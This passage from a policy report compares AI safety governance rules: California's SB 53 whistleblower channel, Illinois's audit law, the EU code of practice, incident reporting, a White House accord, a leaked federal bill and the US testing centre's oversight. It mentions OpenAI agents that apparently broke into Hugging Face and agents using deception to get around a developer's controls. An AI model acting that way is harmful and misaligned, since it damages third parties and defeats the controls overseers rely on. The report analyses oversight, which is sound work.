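| 11 March | She gets a second update | Whether the training run continues in the meantime |
| 31 March | Officers and directors have received her report and the company's response, unless it had already circulated that quarter's reports | Whether the directors discuss them |
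| 30 June | Officers and directors have received them in any case | Whether anybody has to act |

The last date is possible because the company only has to share reports with its officers and directors once each quarter. If that means a calendar quarter, and the company had circulated its reports on 8 January, it could wait until 30 June to circulate more. Her report would then take 170 days to reach a director, and the training run might have finished long before. The law does not require the company to forward her report the same day, though a well-run company would.

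The company must send monthly updates to someone whose name it doesn't know, so the channel must carry messages in both directions. A manager who reads the report could still guess who wrote it, because only a few people may know that the monitoring was off. If the writer accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the report with that person, but the other officers still receive it, including any who work for the accused.

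She doesn't have to wait for any of this. From the first day, she can bypass her managers and take the matter to California's Attorney General or a federal authority, and the company is not allowed to stop her. The Attorney General can sue the company for up to $1 million for failing to comply with its own framework, but someone in that office would first have to understand why the missing monitoring was important. SB 53 does not give the office power to halt a training run.

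### Protection from retaliation in California

The law bars a developer from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a concern to the authorities, her superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. She must have reasonable cause to believe there is a danger or a breach. If she sues, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons without the report.

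This would help someone like the hypothetical Boeing engineer whose supervisor ranked her 18th out of 20, because the company would have to justify the ranking. But an engineer who reported anonymously may first have to show that her manager knew or guessed who she was. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. If the employee wins, the court can also make the company pay her legal fees.

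Outside assessors and journalists are not on the list of protected recipients. If one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed sued under SB 53, his disclosures to managers and executives could be protected, but those to METR probably would not be. He would also have to show that he had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger, which is harder when the concern is about future model designs. OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him for how he handled information even if he had not raised safety concerns.

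The $1 million penalty is in a different part of the law, which covers frameworks, false statements and incident reports. A company that never set up the internal channel would therefore face a lawsuit from an employee, but not that fine.

### Illinois: a yearly audit

Illinois adopted much the same rules in July 2026 and added an audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois law the first in the United States to require third-party audits of large AI developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The thresholds for computing power and revenue are the same as California's.

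The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The auditor must also be competent, which includes having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Its report must list everyone involved and disclose any conflicts of interest they have.

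These conditions address the crudest ways of buying a good result, but auditors still have an ordinary reason to please the company, which chooses its auditor and can pick a different one next year. Meta has less freedom with its privacy assessor, since an official of the Federal Trade Commission must approve the choice. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest". A firm that earned $500,000 a year from the audit and $20 million from advising the same developer on taxes would have an obvious reason to go easy on the developer, and a court might have to decide whether the Act allows that arrangement.

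The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the rules on frameworks, reports and truthful statements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including how the company designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for them. This part of the law bears most directly on reporting lines. An auditor could find that a company has named a head of safety but given her no staff, and that executives have overruled her every time she asked for a delay.

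To find that out, the auditor would need to talk to people. The Act guarantees access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, but does not mention interviews. The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid notes or copies. Such limits are reasonable for protecting model designs from competitors, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare two documents' accounts of the same test.

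The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state. The Act does not require the auditor to report to the board, so a chief executive could receive the findings and decide how to present them to the directors. It also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so if a developer hired its first auditor in late 2028, the public might not see a report until well into 2029.

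A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a later violation. Even for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is less than a day's revenue. The largest developers would barely notice the fine, so the published report probably matters more to them.

Illinois also copied California's internal channel, with the same monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, but gave it weaker enforcement. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California lets covered employees sue over retaliation, while the Illinois Act and New York's RAISE Act expressly bar private lawsuits. The Illinois Act sets no penalty for retaliation or for lacking a channel. An employee there would have to rely mainly on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which remains in force.

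### The European Union's four responsibilities

The EU has the most detailed rules on how a company organises its safety work. Its AI Act places duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes one way to fulfil them. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can follow the code or show compliance in another way. The duties apply by default to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* nevertheless records the lead drafters' assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered.

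The safety chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) divides responsibility for large-scale ("systemic") risks into four parts. The last column shows how each part would apply to the invented agent's failed test, although a fault that small would probably not count as a systemic risk.

| Responsibility | Who would hold it | In the case of the failed test |
|---|---|---|
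| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another independent body | Directors ask why the finding stopped with one manager |
| Ownership | The executives who run research or product development | The head of product has to deal with the six failures |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who runs neither research nor product development | A chief risk officer's staff assess the risk themselves |
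| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | An auditor tells the board whether the process works |

This is close to the three lines model, with the board added. It also combines the main point of each side in the dispute over where safety staff belong. The head of research owns the risk and can't dismiss it as another department's job, but someone else at the same level has to watch how he handles it.

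Several of the arrangements described earlier would fit this badly. If Anthropic gave the support and monitoring role to Jared Kaplan, its Responsible Scaling Officer, he would be monitoring research he helps lead as chief science officer. Mia Glaese would have the same problem at OpenAI, because she runs part of research as well as safety. Google's global affairs division does better on this point, since its leaders build neither models nor products. Any of these companies could comply by giving the role to another executive. They could also argue that a different division of work suits them, because the four-part scheme is the simplest way to meet the requirement but not the only one.

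The code requires a developer to give the people in all four roles appropriate staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge, without setting amounts. After leaving DeepMind, Google's responsibility team would need access to information most, and its managers could cite the code to ask for it. But this part of the code does not give the monitoring executive a veto, so she could have her own budget and full access to the model, object to its release, and still be overruled in favor of the head of product.

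Developers also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code suggests signs of one, such as staff saying in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, and developers not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about risks. These are examples of what to look for, so they protect employees much less than a right to sue would. The experts who drafted the code acknowledged gaps in EU protection for whistleblowers and asked the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, to open its own anonymous channel.

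### When European rules call for outside evaluators

The code, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test the models it covers. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions. A developer can forgo external evaluation if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer could not find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a good deal because such evaluators are scarce.

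A developer that uses an exception must justify it to the AI Office in a Model Report, where it also describes its safety tests and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. If it uses outside evaluators, it must explain why it chose them and include any available reports from them. The evaluators decide what to publish, within their confidentiality agreements. They are also entitled to technical access that outside testers often lack, such as access to the model's internal activity and chain of thought.

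The Model Report must contain all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen examples from each test. These examples help the AI Office check whether the developer has interpreted its results fairly, but five can easily miss rare failures. If a test failed in 6 of 200 runs, five random examples would have only a 14% chance of including a failure, while 100 would have a 99% chance. The AI Office can ask for more examples, but it needs staff with the time and skill to read them.

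The developer must normally submit the report by the time the model goes on sale, though in some cases it has up to 15 business days longer. The AI Office therefore acts after a release, whereas the FAA approves an aircraft in advance. Under the timetable the Future of Life Institute describes, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls since 2 August 2026. A recall is a stronger power than anything in SB 53 or SB 315, but customers may have used the model for weeks before the Commission orders one.

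### Reports that have to leave the company

All three sets of rules require developers to report serious incidents to a public authority, whatever an executive decides. In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. In Illinois, it has 72 hours from when it has facts supporting a reasonable belief that one occurred. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU code sets deadlines by type of harm, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to health or property.

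The definitions of a reportable incident may matter more than the deadlines. Because OpenAI's agents killed and injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, the attack would probably be reportable under the Californian and Illinois definitions only if the agents had used deception to get around OpenAI's own controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under the EU code, a serious cyberattack is enough, and a developer must report it within five days of learning, or having good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. OpenAI took a week to trace the attack and concluded on 20 July 2026 that its agents were probably responsible. The five days would have run from that date, so the report would have been due by 25 July.

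### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

These are sensible requests, since several of these companies lacked an outside auditor and a board committee when SaferAI scored their frameworks in 2025. But nobody has to check whether the companies follow through. In November, the administration had still not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

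A company could make the accord binding on itself by writing the auditor and the committee into its published safety framework. SB 53 would then require it to comply with the framework, and California's Attorney General could sue if it didn't. Whether the six companies do this will be a good indication of how seriously they take the accord.

### The leaked draft of a federal bill

A federal law could also override many of the states' rules. In autumn 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately became public. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that it would bar states from requiring developers to publish their safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. He says this would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York.

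He does not list employee protections among the things states would lose, but SB 53's internal channel partly depends on the rules about frameworks. If those rules no longer applied, the engineer who found the monitoring switched off could not report a breach of the company's framework as a breach of the law, and would have to show a catastrophic danger instead.

The draft would also let the federal government stop a dangerous training run, under strict conditions. The Secretary of Commerce would have to personally approve a detailed case and take it to one federal court in Washington. The government would have to prove that the risk was imminent, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and show that no milder measure would work. An order would lapse after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

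Wiblin objects most strongly to relying on one official. If the secretary misjudged the danger or had political reasons to ignore it, nobody else could go to the court. The draft is also apparently meant to remove states' power to halt a model in an imminent catastrophe, although a gap in the leaked wording would leave that power in place. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court. Like a backup channel inside a company, this would bring more valid cases and more false alarms to a judge.

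Anthropic's answer is available mainly through Wiblin, a critic. He reports that its head of federal affairs published a long defence, and that Dario Amodei conceded the company could have handled the matter better, which he attributed to communication. Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause on state laws so that states could set standards for evaluators and decide whether companies must have a kill switch. It had apparently not offered to let states halt training or deployment themselves.

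There are reasons to support such a bill. Wiblin himself accepts that Anthropic, which has clashed with the Trump administration, has grounds to fear officials who could use a broad stop power to extract political favours. The strict conditions would protect a developer from that. A single national rule would also save companies' safety staff from having to produce evidence of the same thing for several states. But Illinois already reduces duplication without giving up the audit. A developer can satisfy the state's law by complying with a designated federal law, if that law requires equivalent or stricter audits and incident reports. Congress could set a national standard on those terms, and separate state rules would then add nothing useful.

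### Who the public assessor reports to

The United States also has a public body that tests AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is an independent division of the Commerce Department and was known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

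Critics of the change worry that the White House could alter or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry, whose products are also central to the president's economic plans. He has taken a hands-off approach to AI safety. The informality adds to the problem because pressure may leave no record, for example if someone in the White House phones a scientist to question whether a finding is ready. When a formal superior overrules a test result, there is usually a memo that Congress can request.

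Others argue that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. They have a point, because the centre has little influence to lose. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That would pay for 40 people if each cost $250,000 a year, including equipment and overheads. The experts who drafted the EU's safety chapter wanted 100 for the AI Office's safety unit alone. The centre has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months, and his predecessor lasted only days. A president who listened to the centre's staff could do more about a worrying test result than an obscure office in the Commerce Department.

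But this sort of influence depends on the president wanting to hear the result. Publication would protect the centre better, because companies, Congress and the public could see what it had found. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Members of Congress were already asking why in August, so it seems to have stopped before the new reporting arrangement began, and ending that arrangement might not lead it to publish again.

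This would matter more if Congress passed something like the leaked bill, because the Secretary of Commerce would need a detailed technical case before asking a court to stop a training run, and the centre's staff would be the obvious people to write it. If they answered informally to the White House, the same small group could influence both the evidence of danger and the decision to act on it.
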